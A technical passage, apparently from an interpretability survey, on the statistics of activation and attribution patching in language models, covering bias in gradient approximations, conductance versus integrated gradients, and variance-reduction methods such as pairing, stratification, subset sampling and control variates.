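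- Dropping layer 8 leaves only the direct effect, 1.00.
- Dropping layer 3 removes the head's own output, so the estimate is 0. The formula divides by 11 instead of 12 to make up for this.
- Dropping any of the other ten layers changes nothing, and the estimate stays at 0.01.

The result is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10, ten times the original estimate. It matches the true score only by coincidence. With an exact gradient on both paths, the same calculation would give (1.00 + 10 × 0.10) / 11 ≈ 0.18. GradDrop tends to overstate the scores of components with cancelling effects, and it discards the sign. Both do little harm when an exact check follows, but they make the result unsuitable as an estimate of the signed population score.

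GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B, the three neurons whose ranks it improved most had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two neurons fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation behind its low estimate must have been between indirect paths.

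### How well the corrections work

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to estimate all the scores and then confirm by exact patching which components had the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives that did not use gradients, and the corrections found components that it had ranked too low. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts.

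Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components on a prompt about cities and countries. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs, because the cancellation depends on the pair. They recommend both corrections for a single pair, only the softmax correction for attention components over a dataset, and plain attribution patching for neurons over a dataset. Most patching studies average over a dataset, so they can usually skip GradDrop.

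These results concern noising. On indirect object identification, AtP* was notably worse at predicting denoising effects, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation.

They also tested only how well the methods ranked components, not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. A method that returned half of every true score would have ranked the components perfectly. Their results therefore support using attribution patching to choose components for exact measurement, but don't show how large its bias is.

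Three more methods for faster estimates appeared in 2025: *EAP-GP*, which aims to reduce the effect of saturation, *RelP* (relevance patching), and *GIM*. Méloux and colleagues did not test the stability of any of them. They suggest that *GIM* may have a different pattern of noise, but expect any such method to face the same problems when researchers average its scores and select a circuit.

### Averaging gradients along a path

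Attribution patching relies on the slope at one point. The slopes along the whole way from the corrupted to the clean activation would give the exact score:

$$S = \int_0^1 (a - a') \cdot \nabla f\big(a' + t(a - a')\big)\, dt$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to $f$. But each component needs its own path, with the rest of the model running on the clean input, so the calculation would take at least as much computation as exact patching.

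EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) uses a single path for all components. It moves the whole input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps, by interpolating between the two prompts' token embeddings. At each step, one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. Let $x^0$ be the corrupted input, $x^K$ the clean input and $a^k$ the value of one number in the edge's activation at step $k$. With $M$ for the metric, the contribution of that number is

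$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

and the edge's score is the sum over all the numbers in its activation. The formula multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient.

Wu and colleagues point out that this gives every step equal weight, although the activation may hardly move in some steps and jump in others. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation actually moves in that step:

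$$I_{\text{Cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

The two formulas agree if the activation changes at a constant rate. Both use the same runs, so conductance costs nothing extra.

Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both methods on the GPT-2 and Pythia models. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, that equals about 600 forward passes per pair. Exact patching of all the edges in GPT-2 small takes more than 50 times as much compute. But exact scores for the 144 heads take only 146 passes, so there is no reason to approximate them with 200 steps.

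### A case where integrated gradients reverse the order

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the output is the sum of two branches. The first branch computes $y = x^2$ and adds $y^2$ to the output. The second adds $0.9x$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 increases the first branch's contribution by 1 and the second's by 0.9, and these increases are their exact patching scores.

The gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is $2y$, or $2x^2$ along the path. Since $y$ moves from 0 to 1, integrated gradients give the first branch

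$$(1 - 0) \int_0^1 2x^2\, dx = \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The second branch has a constant gradient, so its score is the correct 0.9. Integrated gradients therefore rank the less important branch first. The error arises because $y$ covers only a quarter of its range in the first half of the path, where its gradient is small, yet that half receives half of the weight. Conductance weights each gradient by the movement of $y$:

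$$\int_0^1 2y\, dy = 1$$

It gives 1 and 0.9, the correct values in the correct order. Other estimates give other answers on the same example:

| Method | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 0.9 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the clean input | 2 | 0.9 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the corrupted input | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of the gradients at the two inputs | 1 | 0.9 |
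| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.9 |

Méloux and colleagues also tested a variant that takes little computation, the average of two gradients. It is exact here only because the gradient is a linear function of $y$. If the first branch added $y^3$ instead of $y^2$, this average would give 1.5, while the true change and conductance would both still be 1.

Conductance needs enough steps to be accurate. With the discrete formulas, the first branch receives these scores:

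| Steps | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Conductance also ranks the branches in the wrong order with fewer than 14 steps, and integrated gradients does so with any number of steps.

### What the ordering theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives the larger absolute score to the branch with the larger patching effect. They call this property additive order preservation. The proof shows that the conductance of a branch equals the change in that branch, so in this setting the sizes of the scores are correct as well as their order.

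The paper proves that integrated gradients lack the property by giving a counterexample with two branches whose true changes are 2/3 and 1. It prints their integrated-gradient scores as 10/3 and 3, which are three times too large. The correct scores, 10/9 and 1, still rank the branches in the wrong order, so the counterexample holds.

In real networks, later components use the outputs of earlier ones, so the network is not a sum of separate branches. Wu and colleagues argue that the result is still relevant because the residual stream is a sum and a first-order expansion of any function is also a sum. But first-order expansions are least accurate where components interact strongly.

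A small change to the example makes conductance and integrated gradients rank the activations incorrectly. Let the output be $y_1 y_2 + 0.8\,y_3$, where all three activations move from 0 to 1 together with the input. Setting either $y_1$ or $y_2$ alone back to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting $y_3$ alone back to 0 lowers it by 0.8. Conductance and integrated gradients both give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which reverses the order. Plain attribution patching from the clean input gives 1, 1 and 0.8, which exactly matches the effects of patching.

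Conductance gives $y_1$ a score of 0.5 because it averages over the whole path, and $y_2$ is still small for much of it. Exact noising gives 1 because it measures the effect of $y_1$ with $y_2$ at its clean value, while denoising gives 0 because it measures that effect with $y_2$ at its corrupted value. Averaging over the path ensures that the conductance scores of the three activations add up to the total change of 1.8, whereas the noising scores add up to 2.8. However, when conductance is used to estimate noising scores, the difference of 0.5 is a bias.

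Conductance also misses effects that occur in a sudden jump, because no gradient along the path captures the jump. Some of the sparse models that Wu and colleagues studied keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change can switch an activation on or off. The circuits they found in these models still reproduced the models' behaviour well.

### The resampling test

Wu and colleagues also tested whether CEAP selects more consistent circuits than EAP-IG when the data change. They used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification and the greater-than task. For each task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement from about 10,000 samples, ran each method on all four, and computed the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for a range of circuit sizes and kept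 the templates separate so that differences between them could not affect the comparison.

CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another as much as or more than EAP-IG's did. The appendix shows the full results only as curves, without a table or an average gain, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The six overlaps at each circuit size come from only four circuits, so they are not independent, and their standard deviation is a poor guide to how much the result would change with new subsamples.

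A method that always selected the same edges would have a perfect Jaccard index, however inaccurate it was, so Wu and colleagues also checked how well the circuits reproduced each model's behaviour. CEAP had no consistent advantage over EAP-IG on this measure. In GPT-2 XL, it reached a given accuracy with smaller circuits for nearly all the subject-verb templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive. One explanation they offer is that testing a circuit means patching all the excluded edges at once, so the activations no longer follow the path along which either method computed its scores.

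They attribute the higher overlap to conductance being the more principled score, and describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP. But the theorem covers only the order of scores for a fixed change of input, not how much the average score varies between samples. The difference between the two formulas is also deterministic for each pair, so it need not add any variance. For example, an estimate that was always two thirds of the true score would be biased, but it would select the same edges as the true scores in every sample. The lower resampling variance is therefore an empirical finding about these models and tasks, and its cause is still unknown.

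### Does attribution patching add noise?

Méloux and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on GPT-2 small. The coefficient of variation of an edge's scores was typically about 0.5 with exact patching, but often above 1 with EAP. They conclude that gradient methods add substantial approximation noise to the natural variation between inputs.

Méloux and colleagues report that the spread of EAP scores is generally lower than that of exact scores. The mean is lower too, and it must have fallen by a larger factor, since the coefficient of variation rose. These measurements do not fit the idea that EAP adds independent noise with a mean of zero, which would raise the spread and leave the average score the same. With such noise, an edge with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 would have a coefficient of variation above 1 only if its spread rose above 1.

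These figures imply a large bias. For example, an edge might have an exact mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5. If its EAP scores have a spread of at most 0.5 and a coefficient of variation above 1, their mean must be below 0.5 in absolute value. EAP would then underestimate the average effect by at least half. This calculation combines statements about typical edges, so it does not give the bias of any particular edge.

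The variance of the estimates shows how an approximation can have errors that differ between pairs and still reduce the spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{S}) = \mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, \varepsilon)$$

Approximation errors reduce the spread of the scores only if their covariance with the exact scores is negative enough to outweigh their variance. That happens when the method underestimates large scores more than small ones, as it might with saturated attention.

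Suppose an edge's exact score is 0.5 on half the pairs and 1.5 on the rest. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0.5. On the pairs with the larger effect, attention is saturated and the gradient estimate is 0, while the other estimates are correct. The estimates then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Their coefficient of variation doubles to 1 because the mean shrinks more than the standard deviation, even though the method adds no randomness.

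The approximation errors still increase the scores' relative variability. If EAP multiplied every exact score by the same factor, the coefficient of variation would stay at 0.5. EAP's coefficient is higher because the errors change an edge's scores by different proportions on different pairs, so Méloux and colleagues are right that a single EAP score is a less reliable guide to the edge's average than a single exact score.

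More data would reduce noise but would not remove this error. With 100 pairs, the average estimate in the example has a standard error of 0.025 but lies 0.75 below the true mean. A bootstrap interval computed from the EAP scores would be narrow and would almost certainly exclude the true value.

Comparing EAP and exact scores pair by pair would show how much of the error is bias. The average difference estimates the bias, and the variation in that difference shows how much the approximation error changes between pairs. Méloux and colleagues leave separating estimator variance from natural variation to future work, although they had already computed the necessary exact scores for GPT-2 small.

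## Reducing variance with a fixed compute budget

A researcher with a fixed number of forward passes can still lower the standard error by allocating them differently. Some of the methods below need no extra runs, while others need new code and stronger assumptions.

### Pairing

The difference between two measurements varies less when whatever raises one also raises the other. Let $A$ and $B$ be the measurements, and let $a$ and $b$ be their deviations from their own means. The deviation of $A - B$ is then $a - b$, whose square is $a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$. Taking the expectation gives

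$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

Patching scores already have lower variance because the clean run and the patched run use the same sentence. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across sentences in both kinds of run, with a correlation of 0.96 between them. The variance of the score is 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 × 0.96 × 2.25 = 0.18, which gives a standard deviation of 0.42. If a researcher ran the clean model on one set of sentences and the patched model on another, the covariance would be zero and the variance would be 4.5, or 25 times as large. Each set would then need 2,500 sentences to match the precision of 100 sentences run both ways.

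The same formula applies to comparisons between two components. Suppose two heads have average scores of 0.90 and 0.80 over 100 pairs, each with a standard deviation of 0.43, and their scores on the same pairs have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is 0.027 if both heads use the same pairs and 0.061 if each head has its own 100 pairs. The difference of 0.10 is therefore 3.7 standard errors with shared pairs and 1.6 with separate pairs.

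To get this benefit, the researcher has to subtract the scores pair by pair and compute the standard error from the differences. The interval for the paired difference, 0.05 to 0.15, excludes zero, even though the heads' separate 95% intervals, 0.82 to 0.98 and 0.72 to 0.88, overlap. To bootstrap the difference, the researcher uses the same resampled pairs for both sides of the comparison. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses paired bootstraps with 1,000 resamples.

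Using the same pairs also prevents the bias that arises when one set is harder than the other. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters et al., 2012) describes a comparison of two kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

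Average patching scores can rank two heads in the wrong order if the heads are tested on different mixes of prompts. Suppose head A scores 0.9 on one template and 0.5 on another, while head B scores 0.8 and 0.4. If 20% of A's prompts but 80% of B's come from the first template, A averages 0.58 and B averages 0.72, even though A scores higher on both templates. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make the wrong order look more certain.

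Pairing needs no extra compute, but it raises the variance of the difference when the two scores are negatively correlated, as they may be if each head matters on a different template. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance is 50% higher than with separate pairs. If differences between templates cause the negative correlation, fixing each template's share of the dataset solves the problem.

### Stratified sampling by template

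Stratified sampling fixes the number of prompts from each template in advance. The researcher draws $n_t$ pairs from template $t$, averages their scores to get $\bar{S}_t$, and weights the averages by the templates' shares $w_t$ in the population:

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_t w_t \bar{S}_t \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \sum_t \frac{w_t^2 \sigma_t^2}{n_t}$$

If each template's number of pairs is proportional to its share, so that $n_t = w_t n$, the variance becomes

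$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t w_t \sigma_t^2$$

Random sampling adds the between-template term $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t w_t(\mu_t - \mu)^2$, which stratifying removes.

Suppose a component's patching score averages 1.2 on one template and 0.6 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each, and the templates have equal shares. The variance within templates is 0.09, and so is the variance between them. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the mean score is 0.042 if the pairs are sampled at random and 0.030 if 50 are sampled from each template. Random sampling would need 200 pairs to reach 0.030.

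The usual standard-error formula still gives about 0.042 for the stratified sample, which does not reflect the gain from stratifying. To include that gain in the reported error, the researcher has to compute the variance within each template and combine the results, or resample pairs within each template when using the bootstrap.

If scores vary more in some templates than in others, sampling more pairs from those templates can reduce the variance further. The variance is lowest when $n_t$, the number of pairs from template $t$, is proportional to $w_t \sigma_t$, where $w_t$ is the template's share of the population and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of its scores. For example, with 100 pairs and two templates that have equal shares and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, the best allocation is about 17 pairs from the first and 83 from the second. This gives a variance 31% lower than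 50 pairs from each.

The weights are then essential. If the component averages 1.2 on the template with 17 pairs and 0.6 on the other, the plain average of the 100 scores is about 0.70, while the weighted average is the correct 0.90. The best allocation also differs between components, but a sweep over all heads normally uses a single set of pairs. Proportional numbers are safer for a sweep because, apart from rounding, they never give a higher variance than random sampling.

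A researcher who has already drawn prompts at random can get most of the same benefit by applying the weights $w_t$ afterwards, provided every template has enough prompts for a stable average. Neither version helps with claims about new templates.

Groups based on the scores themselves, like those of Rai and colleagues, would make poor strata for estimating an average because their shares of the population are unknown.

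### Subset sampling

Kramár and colleagues describe a method that patches many components at once and works out their separate effects afterwards:

1. Draw a pair at random and run the model on the clean and the corrupted input.
2. Include each component in a set with probability $p$, independently of the others.
3. Run the clean input again with every component in the set patched. The set's effect is the clean metric minus the patched metric.
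4. Add this effect to one running total for each component in the set, and to a different running total for each component outside it.
5. After $m$ sets, divide each total by the number of sets it contains and subtract:

$$\hat{\mu}_e = (\text{mean effect of sets with } e) - (\text{mean effect of sets without } e)$$

If sets with a given head lower the logit difference by 2.6 on average and sets without it lower the logit difference by 2.1, the head's estimated score is 0.5. The other components appear equally often in both kinds of set, so their effects cancel on average.

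With $s$ for the spread of the set effects, the standard error is approximately

$$SE \approx s\sqrt{\frac{1}{mp} + \frac{1}{m(1-p)}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 1,000 sets and $p = 0.1$, about 100 sets contain the component and 900 do not, so the standard error is √(1/100 + 1/900) ≈ 0.105 times $s$. The standard error can still be large, because $s$ includes the effects of all the other components in the set and can be much larger than the spread of a single component's score.

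Subset sampling may save no compute when there are few components. Suppose ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have a mean score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 across pairs, the rest have no effect, and the scores are independent and additive. The effects of patching sets of heads then have a standard deviation of 0.54, and 1,000 sets give a standard error of about 0.06 for every head. If each set uses a new pair, this takes 3,000 forward passes. Exact patching on 20 pairs takes 2,920 passes and gives the same standard error for the ten important heads. It also gives the other 134 heads their correct score of zero, while subset sampling gives each of them an error of about 0.06.

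Subset sampling becomes useful when there are many more components. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so 3,000 passes are too few to patch every neuron on even one pair. If only ten of those neurons had an effect, with the same scores as the heads above, subset sampling would still have a standard error of about 0.06.

#### Additivity and bias

The cancellation relies on an assumption that Kramár and colleagues call node additivity: the effect of patching a set is approximately the sum of the effects of patching its members one at a time. Suppose instead that patching components $e$ and $j$ together has an extra effect $\sigma_{ej}$ beyond the sum. Whenever $e$ is in a set, $j$ is also there with probability $p$ and adds that extra effect. Sets without $e$ never contain it. The expected estimate is therefore

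$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}_e] = \mu_e + p \sum_{j \neq e} \sigma_{ej}$$

The second term is a bias, so running more sets does not reduce it. For example, suppose that patching a head alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.2 because three backup heads compensate, and that also patching any one of the backups adds 0.3 to the effect. The interactions add up to 0.9, so the expected estimate is 0.29 with $p = 0.1$ and 0.209 with $p = 0.01$.

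A lower $p$ reduces the bias but puts each component in fewer sets. In the example with ten important heads, which has no interactions, lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the standard error for those heads from 0.06 to about 0.095. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 after noticing early on that larger values consistently did worse. When more than two components interact, the bias may not be proportional to $p$.

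#### An error in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode in the paper also computes the standard deviation of the set effects, but the formula appears to lack a factor. It subtracts the squared mean from the sum of squares only once, although the correct formula subtracts it once for each set. With $E_k$ for the effect of set $k$, $\bar{E}$ for the mean and $c$ for the number of sets, the standard deviation is

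$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k E_k^2 - c\,\bar{E}^2}{c - 1}}$$

For three sets with effects of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the squares add up to 1.55 and the squared mean is 0.49. The correct formula gives a standard deviation of √((1.55 − 1.47)/2) = 0.20, while the printed formula gives √((1.55 − 0.49)/2) = 0.73. With many sets, the printed formula approaches the square root of the variance plus the squared mean, so it overstates the standard deviation unless the mean effect is zero. The error does not affect the estimated scores and may exist only in the printed version.

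### Correcting attribution scores with exact ones

Control variates, a standard statistical method, can combine attribution patching's biased scores for many pairs with exact patching's unbiased scores for a few. The method subtracts a multiple of a second, correlated quantity from the quantity being estimated, then adds back the same multiple of the second quantity's known average. *Efficient Attention via Control Variates* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same general formula for a different purpose, to approximate the attention calculation.

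For patching scores, the average of the second quantity is not known, but it is cheap to estimate. Let $S_i$ be the exact score on pair $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ the attribution score. The researcher computes attribution scores on $N$ pairs and exact scores on a random sample of $n$ of them:

$$\hat{\mu}_{cv} = \frac{b}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{S}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(S_i - b\,\hat{S}_i\big)$$

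The number $b$ sets the weight on the attribution scores. For any fixed $b$, the terms with $\hat{S}$ cancel in expectation, so the estimate's expected value is the population score even if attribution patching is biased.

Suppose the exact scores average 0.95 on 100 pairs, and the attribution scores average 0.78 on the same pairs but 0.70 on all 10,000. The component evidently matters somewhat more on the 100 pairs than on the full set. With $b = 0.9$, the estimated average exact score for all 10,000 pairs is 0.9 × 0.70 + (0.95 − 0.9 × 0.78) ≈ 0.88.

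The best value of $b$ is the slope of a regression of the exact scores on the attribution scores. With $\sigma$ for the spread of the exact scores and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two kinds of score, the variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_{cv}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1 - \rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, $n = 100$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the variance is $\sigma^2$ × (0.0036 + 0.000064), compared with $\sigma^2$ × 0.01 for the 100 exact scores alone. This is a 2.7-fold reduction, equivalent to patching 273 pairs exactly. The gain depends heavily on the correlation. Even with unlimited attribution scores, the variance falls by a factor of only 1.3 if the correlation is 0.5, but by a factor of 10 if it is 0.95.

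#### When the correction saves compute

The extra attribution scores also require compute. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, exact patching takes 146 forward passes per pair, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of four. The table compares designs for these heads, again with a correlation of 0.8.

| Exact pairs | Attribution pairs | Forward passes | Variance relative to 100 exact pairs |
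|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 14,600 | 1 |
| 82 | 656 | 14,600 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 54,600 | 0.37 |
| 374 | 0 | 54,600 | 0.27 |

For the heads, 10,000 attribution pairs are a poor use of compute, because the same passes would pay for another 274 exact pairs and give a lower variance. The best ratio of attribution pairs to exact pairs is

$$\frac{N}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{exact}}}{c_{\text{attr}}} \cdot \frac{\rho^2}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

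where $c_{\text{exact}}$ and $c_{\text{attr}}$ are the costs per pair. For the heads, this is about 8, and the variance falls by 46% at no extra cost. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, exact patching on 100 pairs takes about 3.2 million passes, and 10,000 attribution pairs add only about 1%. The correction is then almost free.

A more accurate approximation would correlate more strongly with the exact scores, but it may be too slow to help. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope of the metric changes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* timed such corrections on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B for the indirect object task. Correcting 256 neurons per layer took 19 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for plain attribution patching, and lowered the relative error from 1.47% to 1.32%. A multi-step version took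 132 seconds, longer than the 125 seconds it took to patch all the neurons in the layer exactly.

#### Choosing b

Setting $b = 1$ is simpler, since the researcher adds the average error of the attribution scores to their mean, but it can increase the variance. For the edge with saturated attention in the previous section, the exact scores were 0.5 on half the pairs and 1.5 on the rest, and the attribution scores were 0.5 and 0 respectively. The difference $S - \hat{S}$ is therefore 0 or 1.5, and its variance is 0.56, more than twice the variance of the exact scores. The best slope for this edge is −2, which makes $S + 2\hat{S}$ equal to 1.5 on every pair and removes the variance from the exact sample.

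A slope fitted to the same $n$ pairs introduces a small bias, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Fitting the slope on separate pairs avoids this bias but uses up some of the exact scores. With only five or ten exact pairs, the fitted slope may be so unreliable that the exact average alone is better.

#### A published test

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* tests a version with $b = 1$ on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, it uses 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts to estimate the average error in each head's attribution scores. It then corrects the average attribution scores on 100 other prompts without doing any patching on them.

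On a task where the models complete facts, the correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. Only 13% to 18% of the heads had any exact measurements, and the rest kept their uncorrected scores. Averaging the same exact measurements without attribution scores gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error across all models and tasks. This gap is a good reason to model the errors when exact measurements are this sparse.

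On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5, the control variate correction raised the error by 52%. The paper considers this consistent with selection bias, because it chose which exact measurements to make by the size of the attribution scores. If a head is measured only on prompts where its attribution score is unusually large, its average error may differ from the average on all prompts. The cancellation that makes the control variate unbiased requires a random sample.

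The paper's experiments on single prompts show the same problem more directly. They estimated one correction from some of the neurons in a layer and applied it to the others. Basing the correction on the neurons with the largest attribution scores made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled the error for Gemma-2-9B on indirect objects. On that model, setting aside 64 of the 256 exact measurements for a representative sample of neurons reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same runtime to patch the neurons with the largest scores.

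Calibration also takes compute up front. Where the dataset correction helped, the paper projects that it would save more compute than calibration used after about 530 to 2,740 prompts. With only 100 prompts, exact patching of the heads with the largest attribution scores was always a better use of the compute.

### Spending more pairs near the cut-off

A researcher who only wants to find the 20 heads with the largest effects does not need equally precise scores for all 144. Heads that score far from the cut-off need few pairs, so most of the budget can go to heads near it.

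Suppose the budget is 14,400 patched runs, enough for 100 pairs per head. Measuring every head on 20 pairs takes 2,880 runs. If the intervals of 24 heads then include the cut-off, the remaining 11,520 runs allow another 480 pairs for each of them. Those heads end up with 500 pairs instead of 100, and their standard errors are less than half as large.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, automate this with a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing trials among options while learning which are best. They wanted to find the most important filters, or groups of neurons, in image-recognition networks. Their score for a filter is its Shapley value, the average loss of performance from removing it after a random selection of the other filters. The algorithm repeats these steps:

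1. Take a new sample for every filter that is still undecided.
2. Update each filter's average and its confidence bounds.
3. Find the $k$-th largest average. A filter stays undecided only if this value lies between its bounds by more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Stop when no filter is undecided.

On a face-classification network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit algorithm needed fewer than 10,000 for most of them. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same rule to choose important neurons in networks that learn a series of tasks.

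These experiments replaced filter outputs with their dataset means, so they do not show how much compute the method would save with pairs of prompts. For patching, each sample would be one patched run on a new pair. All components should be patched on the pairs in the same order, so that any two can still be compared on the pairs they share.

The savings depend on the gaps between scores. If two heads' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.43 and their correlation is 0.8, narrowing the 95% margin of error on their difference to the size of the gap takes about 114 shared pairs for a gap of 0.05, and about 11,400 for a gap of 0.005. Without a tolerance for small gaps, the algorithm could use the whole budget comparing two heads with almost identical scores, although it hardly matters which of them is included in the list.

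Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow here because the algorithm checks many components many times, and each check is another chance of a mistake. Ghorbani and Zou used empirical Bernstein bounds, which require measurements with a fixed range. Unlike accuracy, the logit difference has no fixed range, so a patching study that uses it would need a different bound or a bounded metric.

Stopping early also biases the averages. If a head happens to have low scores on its first 20 pairs, the algorithm drops it and keeps the low average. If the first scores are too high, the algorithm may keep sampling the head, and further pairs correct the error. Measuring the selected heads again on new pairs gives unbiased scores.

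#### Finding large effects first

Kramár and colleagues use a simpler adaptive method when the population is a fixed list of pairs. Each round patches every unfinished component on one new pair, ranks the components by the average size of their effects so far, and measures the highest-ranked ones on all the remaining pairs. The number of components finished in each round is the total number of components divided by the number of pairs, which is about one head per round with 144 heads and 120 pairs. The two patching steps therefore take about the same number of runs.

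This method targets the largest effects and does not concentrate on the cut-off. It works best when components with a large average effect have a large effect on most pairs. A component with a large effect on only a few pairs may not be fully measured until many rounds have passed.

Kramár and colleagues recommend searching by blocks, especially for a single pair. The researcher divides the components into random blocks, patches each block as a whole, and then patches the members of the highest-scoring blocks one by one. With blocks of 60, the neurons of GPT-2 small form 615 blocks, and checking every neuron in the top ten blocks takes another 600 runs. The total of 1,215 runs is about 3% of the number needed for an exhaustive search. But the search can miss two important neurons in the same block if their effects cancel.

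#### Learning where attribution patching fails

Exact measurements can also target the components whose attribution scores are least reliable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* used calibration prompts to estimate how large each head's errors tend to be, then, on each new prompt, patched the 16 to 128 heads with the largest expected errors. It compared this with patching the heads with the largest attribution scores, using the same total compute.

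With 10,000 prompts and 16 heads patched per prompt, learning was projected to reduce the error by 12% on indirect objects in Qwen3-8B but increase it by 29% on the same task in Qwen2.5. With 1,000 prompts, the simpler rule did significantly better in 108 of the 120 comparisons, and learning did better in none. Most patching datasets have no more than a few thousand prompts, so the simpler rule is a better default.

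### Shrinkage and robust means

Shrinkage and robust means change only how a researcher combines patching scores, so they need no extra runs. Both are standard in statistics, but the studies cited here do not test this proposed use.

Shrinkage moves each component's average towards the mean of all components, by a larger amount if the average is less precise:

$$\tilde{\mu}_e = w_e\,\hat{\mu}_e + (1 - w_e)\,\bar{\mu} \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_e = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_e^2}$$

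Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean over components and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of their population scores. If $\tau = 0.2$ and a head's standard error is 0.1, the weight is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. If the mean over all heads is 0.05, shrinkage changes an estimate of 0.90 to 0.73. If these values of $\bar{\mu}$ and $\tau$ are correct, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error, averaged over heads, by 20%.

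Shrinkage reduces the average error across components but biases the estimates for individual ones. This is a problem if a few heads have large effects and the rest have almost none, because shrinkage pulls the important heads' scores towards zero. If all components have the same standard error, shrinkage also leaves their ranking unchanged, so it cannot help select a circuit. It may be more useful for estimating a component's average score on each template when some templates have only a few prompts. The researcher would then shrink each template's average towards the component's overall average.

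*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses shrinkage in its model of error sizes, but not when correcting the average scores. In the error-size model, the estimate from a head's own $n$ measurements gets a weight of $n / (n + 5)$, so with five measurements the result is halfway between that estimate and the pooled one.

Robust estimates of the mean limit the influence of extreme scores. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest scores and averages the rest. For the eight scores in the earlier worked example, dropping one at each end gives 0.88, close to the ordinary mean of 0.90. The trimmed mean would not change if the largest score were 16 instead of 1.6. The median of means instead splits the pairs into random groups, averages the scores in each group and takes the median of those averages.

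The trimmed mean and the median of means can both discard a real effect along with the noise. The earlier component that scores 10 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a population score of 0.1, but a mean that trims 10% at each end will almost always be 0. With 100 pairs in ten groups, the median of means will almost always be 0 as well. With much larger groups, the median of means approaches 0.1, while the trimmed mean stays near 0.

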